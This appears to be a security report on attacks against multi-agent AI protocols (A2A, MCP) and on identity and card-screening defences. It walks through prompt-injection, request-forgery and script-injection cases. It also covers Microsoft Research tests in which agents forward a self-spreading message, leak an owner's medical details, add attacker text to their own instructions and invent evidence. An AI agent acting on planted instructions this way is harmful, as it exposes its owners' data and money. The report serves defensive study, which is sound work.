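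Unit 42 considers MCP less vulnerable, because its servers usually handle each call separately and run fixed code instead of a language model. An update in late July 2026 made the core of MCP stateless, so requests no longer depend on a session with a particular server instance, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French news article. This change may not help much if the client's model still has the server's earlier replies in its context window. An operator can also put a language model behind an MCP tool, and the client wouldn't necessarily know.

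### Files with hidden code

A malicious provider can also use its reply to attack the user's browser. In A2A, a finished piece of work is called an artifact, which can be a formatted document or a web page. In the script-injection attack from A2ASecBench, the provider waits until a user asks for such a document, then returns the expected content with code added. If the browser runs the code, the code could read private data or take over the user's logged-in session. This is known as cross-site scripting, and web developers normally prevent it by removing or disabling code before a page displays the content.

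Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate for this attack, counting an attempt as successful if a file containing a marker reached the client agent. The code did not have to run in a browser.

The test code was also inside a Markdown code block, which most viewers display as plain text, so many of these files might have been harmless even when opened. Nothing in the sample system stopped the files from reaching the client, but the danger to a user depends on the program that displays them.

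This attack doesn't require weak discovery. Li and colleagues tried the same pattern on LangGraph, which has no discovery step, and it again succeeded every time. An intruder who took over a verified provider could make it return the same kind of file.

### When the caller attacks the provider

In A2ASecBench's request-forgery attack, the user attacks the provider. The user asks a hotel agent for prices and includes an address to get them from. That address points to something inside the provider's network that the user can't reach from outside. The host agent forwards the request, the hotel agent fetches the contents with its own access rights, and the user receives them.

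The hotel agent is a confused deputy here, like the client in Keysight's experiment.

The attack also succeeded in every trial, and this test was more demanding than the one for script injection because the hotel agent had to fetch the forbidden address and a marker stored there had to reach the client. The result doesn't show how much a real attacker would find. Li and colleagues chose the marker in advance and tested addresses where the agent could read it, but a company's internal services might require a password.

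Real products have had similar flaws. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* describes one in an MCP server for Grafana, a program companies use to monitor their computer systems. A caller could make the server send requests to internal addresses that the caller couldn't otherwise reach. The flaw had a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, and Grafana has fixed it.

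Pillar Security, which found the flaw, also discovered that a caller without a login could invent a session ID and use it to call tools. The server checked the ID's format but didn't check for a valid credential. A client makes a similar mistake if it trusts an agent card because the card passes a format check.

Verifying the provider's card does not prevent request forgery, because the provider is honest. Discovery helps the attacker only slightly, through a public card that shows where to find the provider and what it can do. A login requirement would keep out strangers, but a paying customer or an intruder with a customer's password could still send the request. A version of the attack also succeeded every time on LangGraph.

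### A message that spreads

An attacker who reaches one agent may be able to reach others through it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a person. Their models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agent could then post on a forum, send private messages, transfer money or trade goods.

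In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message presented as a relay game. The rules required each player to look up private data in its owner's wallet, send that data back, choose another agent from the platform's directory and forward the rules to it. All six agents in the test group did so.

The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached a limit on how many actions they could take. By then, the agents had made over 100 calls to language models at their owners' expense.

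The attacker had to contact only one agent, because each victim used the directory to find the next. After that first contact, every message came from a genuine agent on the platform, so identity checks would have found nothing wrong. An agent that a company had verified could pass the message on in the same way.

Each agent in the test forwarded the message to one other agent. If each had sent it to three new agents, six rounds of forwarding would have reached 1,092 agents.

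### Honest agents as go-betweens

An attacker can also use an honest agent to question another one. In a second Microsoft Research test, the attacker wanted personal details that one agent held about its owner. The attacker told a different agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup.

The go-between wrote its own friendly questions and sent them to the target. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The go-between passed all of this to the attacker. The target had no sign that an attacker was involved, because it had dealt only with a legitimate agent.

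Weak identity checks mattered more in a test with fake auditors. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the platform's standard registration. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it.

One victim received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had been talking to and a summary of each private conversation. Another victim added text from the attacker to its own permanent instructions. A platform that checked who was entitled to call themselves an auditor could have stopped this version of the attack, but someone who took over a real auditor's account would still have got through.

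The researchers also tested whether an attacker could ruin another agent's reputation. They manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation and got a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. If clients chose providers by reputation, an honest agent could lose its work to an attack like this.

These are individual cases, and Microsoft Research gives no success rates. Some agents refused to cooperate with the fake auditors, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". After another agent's post about privacy became popular, others repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked earlier in the tests. A network's resistance may depend on what its agents have recently read, which makes the results hard to apply elsewhere.

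### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026, several news outlets reported on work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. Mohiuddin uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that enter a system through one protocol and then exploit trust between protocols to reach something available only through another.

For example, a company might have a translation agent that receives work through MCP. An attacker plants an instruction in text the agent has to translate. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent over A2A, as if it were an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts other agents inside the company, although it might have rejected the same request from outside. Each protocol may check who is connecting, but neither checks whether the person who wrote the instruction had the right to give it.

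According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, six organisations acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities over five months: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. Details are available mainly for the flaws at Google and Rapid7.

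Google's flaw, which had a severity score of 8 out of 10, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, a tool that connects agents to databases. *CVE-2026-14540*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, closely matches the press descriptions and covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of July 31.

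The toolbox ran some checks on the text that callers supplied, but it followed website redirects without properly checking where they led. An attacker could supply a web path that triggered a redirect to an internal address, and the toolbox would send a request there.

Google's fix checks addresses against lists of allowed and forbidden ranges. The toolbox also now rejects an unsafe base address when it starts rather than at the first request. Mohiuddin called this real protection and noted that most MCP servers had nothing as strong. Rapid7's flaw was minor, with a score of 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

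Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers this a form of prompt injection and disagrees that it is a new class of attack, according to the Russian news item *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

Vervier has a good case. When an agent obeys an instruction planted in a text, that is prompt injection, however many protocols the instruction crosses afterwards. The Google flaw is a form of request forgery, which developers have known how to fix for about twenty years. Mohiuddin's term is still useful because it draws attention to the handover, where the request appears to come from a fellow agent rather than from the outsider who wrote it.

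The published details don't fully show that handover, though. Google's flaw was in a single tool, and the news reports don't trace an attack all the way from MCP to A2A at any of the six organisations. They also don't explain what went wrong at JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate or the two governments.

The attacks exploited agents that already trusted each other inside an organisation, so weak discovery doesn't seem to have caused these problems. A valid signature on the translation agent's card would identify that agent, but wouldn't show where its latest instruction came from. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) points out that every agent in such a chain may be working as its designers intended, which makes the attack hard to detect.

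### Malicious from the start or taken over later?

The value of better checks at discovery depends partly on whether attackers more often publish their own agents or take over honest ones. The closest figures come from OX Security's study of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of the MCP servers OX flagged were malicious in the first version it observed. This suggests that most attackers publish a malicious server from the start, so a good check before first use could stop many of them.

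The 82% figure is uncertain, partly because OX may not have seen the first version of every server. Servers that behave well for months are also harder to catch, so the flagged group probably contains too few of them. OX found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code.

The percentage also counts servers, not the people they harmed. An intruder who took over one popular hotel agent could steal from more guests than dozens of new malicious agents could if clients rarely chose them.

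## Proving who an agent is: signatures, domain names and registries

A client agent can check where a card came from before its model reads any of it. A2A provides card signatures for this purpose. A computer can easily check a signature, but it is much harder to find out whether the signing key belongs to Harbour Stay or to someone else who entered Harbour Stay's name in a form.

### How a card is signed

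A signer has two matching keys. Harbour Stay makes signatures with its private key, which it keeps secret. It gives out the public key so that anyone can check those signatures. Nobody can realistically work out the private key from the public one.

Two programs can write the same card differently, for example with the fields in another order or with extra spaces. A signature covers the exact characters, so these harmless differences would break it. The A2A Protocol specification therefore has both sides convert the card to a standard form first. Signing works like this:

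1. Harbour Stay's software removes the signatures field, because a signature can't cover itself. It also removes certain fields that hold only a default value.
2. It sorts the remaining fields alphabetically and removes unnecessary spaces.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header can also give a web address where clients can get the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with the private key, then adds the signature to the card.

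With only three of its fields, Harbour Stay's card would look like this in standard form:

```json
{"description":"Finds and books hotel rooms in 40 European cities.","name":"Harbour Stay Booking Agent","version":"2.1.0"}
```

The client puts the card it received into the same form, gets the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if even one character has changed.

The rules for default values are fiddly. A program must remove an empty list of protocol extensions but keep an empty list of skills, because the standard requires the skills field. A program that gets this wrong will reject genuine cards, and a developer who sees too many false alarms may switch the check off.

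### Whose key is it?

According to the A2A Protocol specification, a signature lets clients verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider". This works only if the client already knows which key the provider uses. The key address in the header doesn't help on its own, because whoever writes the card also writes the header. An attacker can sign a card in Harbour Stay's name, put their own public key on their own server and give that address in the header. The client then fetches the attacker's key and accepts the signature as valid.

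The client needs proof that the key belongs to the company, and the proof must be something the attacker couldn't have created. The specification lets clients keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't cover how to fill it. A travel company could get Harbour Stay's key from Harbour Stay's staff when the two sign a contract. This works well for twenty hotel partners but not for a search across thousands of hotels the travel company has no contract with.

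Domain names work better on that scale. Rodriguez proposes that an organisation publish its keys at a fixed address on its own domain, so a client that knows the domain can find the keys without relying on the card. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities across MCP and A2A, takes a similar approach for a company's long-running agents. For agents created for a single task, it uses the public key as the identifier. A client can then be sure it is dealing with the same key holder as before, but it can't tell which company that is.

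*AIP* also requires each agent to sign its own identity document, which is meant to expose tampering even if an intruder controls the domain. The signature protects a client that has already stored the agent's original key. A new client takes the key from the document itself, so an intruder can replace the key, sign the document again and pass the check.

Relying on domains also means relying on the companies that register them and issue certificates for them, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out. Those companies usually check only that an applicant controls a domain.

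### Cards without a signature

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI, points out that an unsigned card still conforms to A2A but can fail the client's own policy. Even without a signature, HTTPS shows the client that the card came from the server for that domain and that nobody changed it on the way. But HTTPS doesn't protect a copy that a registry passes on, or help if an intruder has edited the file on the server. Someone who can alter a card could redirect tasks and, as AG2 warns, remove the card's login requirement.

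Checking signatures only when they are present gives very little protection, because an attacker who changes a signed card can also delete the signature. In A2A's Python toolkit, the verifier that Ghumare describes reports an error for a missing signature as well as for an invalid one, so developers who use it can detect the deletion.

A client that can't practically reject every unsigned card could keep a record of which providers have signed their cards before and reject unsigned cards from them. That wouldn't help the first time it encounters a provider.

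### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a detailed proposal for tying agents to domain names. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. It is an April draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

In one example, a payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a lookalike domain with a valid certificate, so the payment agent can't tell the fake from the real supplier. In another example, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model.

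The draft is a working document, not an IETF standard. Its five authors submitted it independently and for information only, and the April revision was set to expire on October 15, 2026.

Under ANS, an agent's name combines its version and its domain. Harbour Stay's booking agent would be named `ans://v2.1.0.agent.harbourstay.example`. An organisation called a registration authority checks who controls the domain and arranges the agent's certificates, which are signed statements that a particular key belongs to a particular name. A public log records each registration, renewal and revocation.

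### From registration to first contact

Suppose Harbour Stay registers version 2.1.0 and the travel assistant then looks for a hotel agent:

1. Harbour Stay creates its keys. It sends the registration authority the agent's domain, version and at least one address for tasks, and asks for an identity certificate. It can also send the card's content, but this is optional.
2. The authority gives Harbour Stay a test to prove that it controls the domain. Harbour Stay has to publish a particular value on its web server or in its DNS records, which are the domain's entries in the internet's address directory.
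3. Harbour Stay gets two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and it can stay the same when the software changes. The identity certificate names version 2.1.0, so each new version needs another one. It has to come from a private issuer because industry rules don't let public issuers include this kind of name.
4. The authority writes the registration to the log, with fingerprints of both certificates. If Harbour Stay sent the card's content, the log gets a fingerprint of that too.
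5. Harbour Stay adds new DNS records that give the location of the card, the location of the log entry and the fingerprint of the server certificate.
6. Independent search services read the log and add the agent to their indexes.
7. The travel assistant finds the agent through one of these services, fetches its card and opens an encrypted connection. It checks the server certificate, compares it with the fingerprints in the DNS records and the log, and confirms that the registration is still active.
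8. If the assistant is also registered, it can present its own identity certificate, so that Harbour Stay knows who is calling. It then sends the Lisbon booking.

The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs until one fingerprint covers them all. Changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint. A client can check that an entry is in the log using only the fingerprints along one path through the tree. For a billion entries, that is about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte.

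The log can't stop a dishonest authority from registering a false agent on Harbour Stay's domain, but Harbour Stay can watch the log for registrations it never requested.

### What ANS checks

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. At bronze, the client checks only the server certificate, as a web browser does. At silver, it also checks the fingerprint in the DNS records, and at gold it checks the log as well. The level describes what the client checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

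The bronze check failed in the $50,000 example. Silver and gold can catch a certificate that someone obtained for a domain they don't control, but they can't expose a lookalike domain. The attacker owns `agent-harbourstay.example`, so they can pass the domain test, add the DNS records, get a log entry and bring their agent to gold without making a false statement about the domain.

Checks on the company behind the domain could expose the attacker, but ANS makes them optional. An agent can use a certificate whose issuer has confirmed the company's legal identity, or its registration can include a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company. These codes are public, so the authority has to confirm that the applicant is entitled to use one. The draft leaves checks on organisations to a separate process, which it doesn't describe.

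An attacker who can block access to the log may also be able to weaken the check. If the client can't reach the log, it drops to silver and records that it did so. Silver depends on DNSSEC, which protects DNS records from forgery, and without it the client drops to bronze. A provider can prevent this attack by attaching a receipt from the log to its card. Without a receipt, a client about to send $50,000 should stop rather than continue at a lower level.

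ANS wouldn't reliably catch the unannounced change of model either. Every software change is supposed to get a new version number and registration, but the authority doesn't inspect the running code, so a change made under the old number doesn't appear in the log. The draft lists proving what code is running as future work.

An operator can revoke a registration, and certificate status lists are meant to show this within five minutes. The authority must also revoke a registration if it finds that the domain has changed owners. Separate monitors compare live DNS records and cards with the log and are meant to detect a DNS change within 24 hours. At 500 bookings a day, an intruder who redirected clients to another card could collect hundreds of guests' details in that time.

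### GoDaddy and the Linux Foundation

The draft's lead author works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates. GoDaddy also runs its own ANS service and advertises it in *Discover Verified AI Agents*. GoDaddy would profit if every agent needed a domain and a certificate, which is a reason to read its advertising carefully, though it doesn't make the draft's design bad.

The draft covers only control of a domain and the version that the operator declared, and leaves audits and records of behaviour to others. This is much less than GoDaddy's promise of "no more uncertainty" about who operates an agent or what it does.

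If a customer bought their domain from GoDaddy, its service accepts their customer account as proof instead of the domain test. Someone who took over that account might therefore be able to register an agent on the domain.

The product page calls ANS an open Linux Foundation standard, but the only connection it describes is GoDaddy's Gold membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Membership doesn't make a company's preferred protocol a foundation standard, and the draft presents ANS as a submission to the IETF. The Linux Foundation does govern A2A, but A2A doesn't require ANS or any other registry.

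There is no good evidence yet of how widely ANS is used. GoDaddy gives no figures for how many agents are registered or how many clients check them, and the draft's figure of 1,000 registrations an hour is a design target.

### Kagenti and identity inside one company

A company that runs all its own agents can identify them more easily because it controls the machines they run on. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Kagenti is under development and is not a supported Red Hat product.

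Kagenti uses SPIRE, which gives each running program a certificate based on the account it runs under. When an agent starts, a helper program gets this certificate, signs the agent's card with the matching key, and includes the certificate in the signature. Kagenti then checks that the certificate comes from the company's own authority and that its account is the one allowed to serve that card.

A certificate from the company's own authority establishes whose key it is, because the company already trusts that authority. A malicious program can copy the finance agent's card, but it can't get a certificate for the finance agent's account unless it runs under that account.

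The identity belongs to the account, not to an individual program. If five agents share one account, Kagenti can't use that identity to tell them apart. A new agent with its own valid account could also have a name that looks almost the same as the finance agent's.

Red Hat also points out that an intruder who compromises the system that builds the software could put an altered card into a legitimate agent, which would then sign it. The developers are considering an extra signature from the build system to show that the card came through an approved process, but an intruder who controlled the build system might be able to produce that signature too.

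A company can run Kagenti in audit mode, which records a mismatch but still trusts the card. Strict mode marks the card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from most of the network. Audit mode is useful while a company fixes honest mistakes, but if the company never switches to strict mode, Kagenti will record an attack without protecting against it.

Kagenti doesn't help the travel assistant judge an outside hotel's agent. The two companies would first have to agree to accept each other's certificates.

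### InterSAGE and its identity cards

InterSAGE, which also issues certificates for skills, is meant to work between companies. Its identity card combines information from several parties, and a central registry signs the result. Zou and colleagues want the card to identify the agent's developer and code as well as the company that runs the agent.

| Part of the identity | Who controls it | What the registry does |
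|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, through a signing key | Checks that the developer has enrolled |
| Code | The system that builds the software | Checks the code's fingerprint |
| Operator | The person who sets up the agent | Checks a login, for example with Google or GitHub |
| Setting, such as the customer and region | The hosting platform | Records it |

The advantage is that an intruder who takes over the operator's account with a stolen password still can't pass off different code as the original developer's work.

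The identity card also limits the agent's permissions. Every later stage can remove permissions but can't add them, so a badly written policy can't give the agent new powers. For example, if the developer allows the agent to search for rooms, charge payment cards and send email, Harbour Stay can remove email but can't add access to files.

The same rule gives a session between two agents only the permissions that both agents have. This is a problem because agents often delegate tasks they can't do themselves. Taken literally, the rule would stop a travel assistant that can't charge payment cards from asking Harbour Stay's agent to charge one.

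### What InterSAGE proves and what it assumes

Zou and colleagues write that they prove InterSAGE's security properties, but the paper contains an informal argument. They leave formal proofs, a full description of the software and tests by attackers to later work. The argument depends on three main assumptions:

- The central registry is honest, and nobody has stolen its main key.
- The software that guards each agent's private key works correctly, and an attacker can't extract the key.
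- The methods for making signatures and fingerprints are secure.

The assumption about signatures and fingerprints is standard. The other two assumptions leave out a compromised registry and a stolen agent key, which are among the most important threats.

The paper also overstates how independent the parts of an identity are. It describes four independently signed parts, but its formula for the identity card includes only the registry's signature, and the registry merely records the agent's setting. A client that checks this signature relies on the registry to have checked everything else.

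The procedure that two agents use to prove their identities has a more serious problem. Normally, each agent signs a random number that the other has just chosen, which shows that the signature is new. In the procedure printed in the paper, each agent signs a number that it chose itself. An attacker who recorded Harbour Stay's number and signature last week could send them to a new client, which could not tell that they were old.

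The agents also calculate a shared secret from the two numbers and two signatures they have just exchanged. Unless a separate encrypted connection protects these messages, anyone who intercepts them can calculate the secret too. Both problems have known fixes, but the procedure is unsafe as printed.

### Five attacks on the four designs

The table compares a plain A2A card signature with ANS, Kagenti and InterSAGE, assuming that the client carries out every check each design requires.

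| Attack | Card signature | ANS | Kagenti | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker honestly registers a lookalike domain | Works unless the client already knows the real company's key | Works at all three levels unless the client also checks the company | Fails for outsiders, who can't get a certificate | Works if the registry enrols the attacker |
| The attacker steals an agent's key | Works until clients stop accepting the key | Works until revocation, but posing as the provider also requires redirecting its traffic | Works until the certificate expires or the company withdraws it | Works until revocation, though the security argument assumes it can't happen |
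| The attacker hijacks a legitimate agent | Works | Works, though monitors may notice changes to the card or DNS records | Works | Works within the agent's existing permissions |
| The attacker takes over the registry or certificate authority | Can't forge a signature for a known key, but can hide or promote cards | Can create false registrations, which the log makes visible | Can create an identity for any agent in the cluster | Can create any identity |
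| The provider signs a card full of lies | Works | Works | Works | Works for general descriptions, but each skill or tool needs a signed certificate |

The schemes differ mainly in how long a thief can use a stolen key. A2A forbids clients to accept revoked keys, but its signing rules don't specify how clients should learn that a company has revoked one. In Rodriguez's scheme, clients store a provider's keys and fetch new ones when a signature fails verification. A signature made with a stolen key still passes, so a client may keep accepting the key until it expires.

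Hijacked agents and dishonest companies pass identity checks because the identities they claim are their own. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat signatures as a supplement to checks on the card's content.

InterSAGE does the most to check the content, but it lets providers choose their own search tags, such as "legal review", without proving that they can do that work well.

### Who should run the registry?

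An open registry that checks only domains is cheap to run because a program can do all the work. ANS has a target of under two minutes for processing a typical registration. If a person spent half an hour on each registration, a registry that received 1,000 an hour would need 500 reviewers working at once.

Human reviewers could catch things that the domain test misses, such as a lookalike name or a company that doesn't exist. But if every update needed a 100-euro review, a provider that updated its agent weekly would pay 5,200 euros a year. A hotel chain could easily afford that, but a family guesthouse might give up on having its agent reviewed. A thief could avoid most of the cost by paying for one review and not declaring any later updates.

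A registry can cut these costs by reviewing only new companies and major changes, but it still has to enforce its basic rules for every entry, as ClawHub's failure to protect its official scopes showed.

A central operator that vets agents can also exclude them. This helps against fraud, but the operator might also reject a competitor, or remove an agent because a government asked it to. Courtney and colleagues want to allow many authorities, logs and search services, so that a company that one of them rejects can go to another, but a fraudster can do the same. Their draft leaves fees, name allocation and dispute settlement to a later paper.

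A single failure at a central authority can affect everyone who relies on it. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Attackers used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 users, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, so its legitimate customers' certificates no longer worked, and the company soon went bankrupt.

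Having more authorities limits the power of each one, but it doesn't necessarily make break-ins less dangerous. If clients accept certificates from 20 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year is about 18%. An intruder at any of the 20 might be able to issue a certificate for Harbour Stay, even if Harbour Stay had never used that authority.

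ANS's log should make such a certificate easier to find, but it works best when separate organisations run the log and the authority. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both, an intruder there could forge records without any independent check on them. They suggest regularly copying the log's final fingerprint to an outside public ledger. This would expose changes to old entries, but a false new registration would enter the log like any other, and somebody would still have to notice it.

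The operator of a central registry can also learn which companies plan to work together, because clients look up providers there before contacting them. ANS leaves search privacy to the search services and encourages them to hide who is searching.

A travel company could use an open registry to find hotels, but limit bookings and payments to those on its own approved list. Its staff would confirm each hotel's domain and key through a contract or by calling a phone number from an independent source. The company would then reject a lookalike domain, even one with a valid certificate. But the list would grow slowly, and an honest new hotel might wait weeks for its first booking.

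## Screening agent cards before they are used

A signature can confirm that Harbour Stay published a card, but somebody still has to check what the card contains. A client or a registry can run a screening program that reads each card and decides whether the client agent's model may see it. The program's value depends on how common bad cards are, how many it catches and how many good cards it rejects by mistake. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured all three for agent cards.

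### The survey of public cards

The researchers took 36.1 million registered domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tried to fetch an agent card from each. They kept a card only if it had all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires. That left 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

Two annotators then read all 310 cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They worked separately and didn't see any program's verdicts. They agreed on 300 cards and disagreed about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After they discussed those ten, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

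The clearest case of manipulation was the card for Einstein, a cryptocurrency agent. Most of its description is ordinary marketing, such as a claim of 94.7% accuracy, but it includes a sentence stating that Einstein should be the top recommendation whenever somebody recommends crypto agents or blockchain analytics tools. That sentence contains no direct command, so a filter for commands would probably miss it. This is probably the card that both annotators labelled malicious. If so, the only malicious card they found was written to win customers, and they found none with instructions to steal data or run code.

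### What the survey misses

The survey covers only cards that anyone can fetch from a public domain, so it leaves out private registries and company networks, where agents may handle more valuable data. The annotators also judged only the text of the cards, not how the agents behave. Few client agents search the open web for unfamiliar agents yet, which gives attackers little reason to put bad cards there. The share of bad cards could rise quickly if more client agents start doing so.

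How common cards are also depends on which hosts are searched. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a smaller search of 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. The search found 65 providers with a card, making cards about 340 times as common there as in the larger survey. Fifteen of the 65 still used the file name from before version 0.3 of A2A, so a search of the current path alone would have missed almost a quarter of them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mention only the current path, so they may have missed similar cards.

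Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every format check, but that number is probably too low because the check treated the `supportedInterfaces` field as a mistake, although version 1.0 requires it. Harbour Stay's card would have failed for this reason. Several cards pointed to MCP servers because their publishers only wanted a standard place to describe a service, so not every card represents an A2A agent.

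### Ten classes of attack

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card manipulation into ten classes. The table's last column shows which part of their screening program is mainly responsible for each.

| Aim | Attack class | What the attacker does | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Plants instructions for the client's model | Language model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Exaggerates to win the task | Language model |
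| | Evaluator manipulation | Writes text for the screening program | Language model |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Lists misleading or false skills | Language model |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmful in combination | Language model |
| | Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's purpose | Both |
| Avoid detection | URL pivot | Gives a misleading address | Fixed rules |
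| | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with unusual characters | Fixed rules |
| | Context pollution | Buries the harmful part in irrelevant text | Fixed rules |
| | Metadata gaps | Omits or contradicts information | Fixed rules |

An attacker can combine several classes in one card, but the simplest impersonation attack doesn't fit the table well. The attacker copies Harbour Stay's card and replaces only the address with a new, ordinary-looking one. The copy contains no suspicious text, so a program that examines one card at a time can't detect it.

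### How SECCARD works

The screening program is called SECCARD, and it has three layers.

The format check discards any file that lacks one of the eight required fields of an agent card. This mostly removes error pages and unrelated files. A poisoned card still passes, because an instruction planted in its description doesn't affect the format.

The fixed rules are ordinary code that first replaces lookalike characters with normal Latin letters, then searches all the card's text for warning signs. These include commands, boasts about ranking, mentions of passwords or money transfers, suspicious addresses, hidden characters and very long descriptions. The rules also compare the words in the agent's description with those in its skills, which can expose a weather agent that offers cryptocurrency payments. Each warning sign adds points. A card with 3 to 7 points counts as suspicious, and one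 with 8 or more counts as malicious. Einstein's card scored as suspicious.

Code of this kind takes little compute, gives the same result every time and isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. But it can't check whether a claim makes sense, so the last layer is a language model separate from the client agent's own. This model has no tools and keeps no memory between cards. A planted instruction can therefore cause a wrong verdict, but it can't make the model send anyone's payment details anywhere. Attackers can write text aimed at this checking model, and the models in the study caught between 20% and 97% of such attempts in altered real cards.

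The checking model reads less of a card than a client might. It gets the name, description, provider, two address fields and skills, but not the descriptions of protocol extensions or login methods. It also stops after 6 kilobytes. More than 95% of the public cards fit within that limit, but an attacker can write a longer one and put the harmful part past the cutoff. The fixed rules offer some protection, since they read the extra fields and flag very long descriptions. A simpler remedy is to give the client's model only the text that the checking model has read.

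SECCARD leaves each operator to decide how to combine the verdicts of the fixed rules and the checking model. The results below are for the model alone, so they don't show how much the rules would add.

### Results for nine models

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine language models as the checker, with the same instructions for each, on three sets of cards:

- the 310 public cards as found, counting the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as bad
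- 60 benign public cards, plus ten altered versions of each, one for every attack class
- 260 bad cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch, with attacks ranging from obvious to subtle

In the table, "FP" is the false-positive rate.

| Checking model | As found: recall | As found: FP | Altered: recall | Altered: FP | Synthetic: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
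| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
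| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the altered and synthetic cards. On the cards as found, it caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 good ones. The two annotators agreed with each other about as well before their discussion. Measured against one annotator's labels, the other had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%. People can disagree so much about what counts as suspicious that no checker could score perfectly on these cards.

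When a client only had to decide whether to let a public card through, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 7 of the 310 cards wrong, compared with 17 for GPT-5.5. But Gemini missed almost a third of the altered cards, so it seems to do well only when there are few deliberate attacks.

Recall was scored differently across the sets of cards. For the cards as found, labelling a bad card either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted as catching it. For the altered and synthetic cards, only "malicious" counted as catching a malicious card. An operator who holds back cards with either label would therefore catch at least as many of the malicious altered and synthetic cards as the table suggests.

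The synthetic set has no good cards, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9%, which is less impressive given that it also flagged 45.7% of the good public cards. By contrast, Mistral Nemo caught only about a quarter of the synthetic cards.

A more expensive or slower model isn't always a better checker. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught more altered and synthetic cards than Claude Opus 4.8 and took 1.3 seconds per card, about a third of the time Opus took. The three models that ran on the researchers' own GPU, Llama, Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo, were the weakest on both sets.

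The models differed widely in how well they detected ranking manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 altered cards of this type, while GPT-5.4-mini caught 52% and Phi-4 caught 17%. This may be because even people find it hard to tell advertising from manipulation.

### A puzzle in the false-positive rates

GPT-5.5's 1.7% error rate is one mistake on 60 good cards. Those cards came from the same 282 on which it made 14 mistakes. At that rate, we would expect about three mistakes on 60 cards, so the lower count could be luck.

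Luck can't explain the results for some of the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 73 of the 282 good cards, so we would expect about 16 mistakes in a random sample of 60, but it made only three. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 9 when we would expect about 27. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the researchers sampled or prepared the cards. Until that difference is found, 5.0% is the safer estimate for GPT-5.5 because it comes from nearly five times as many cards.

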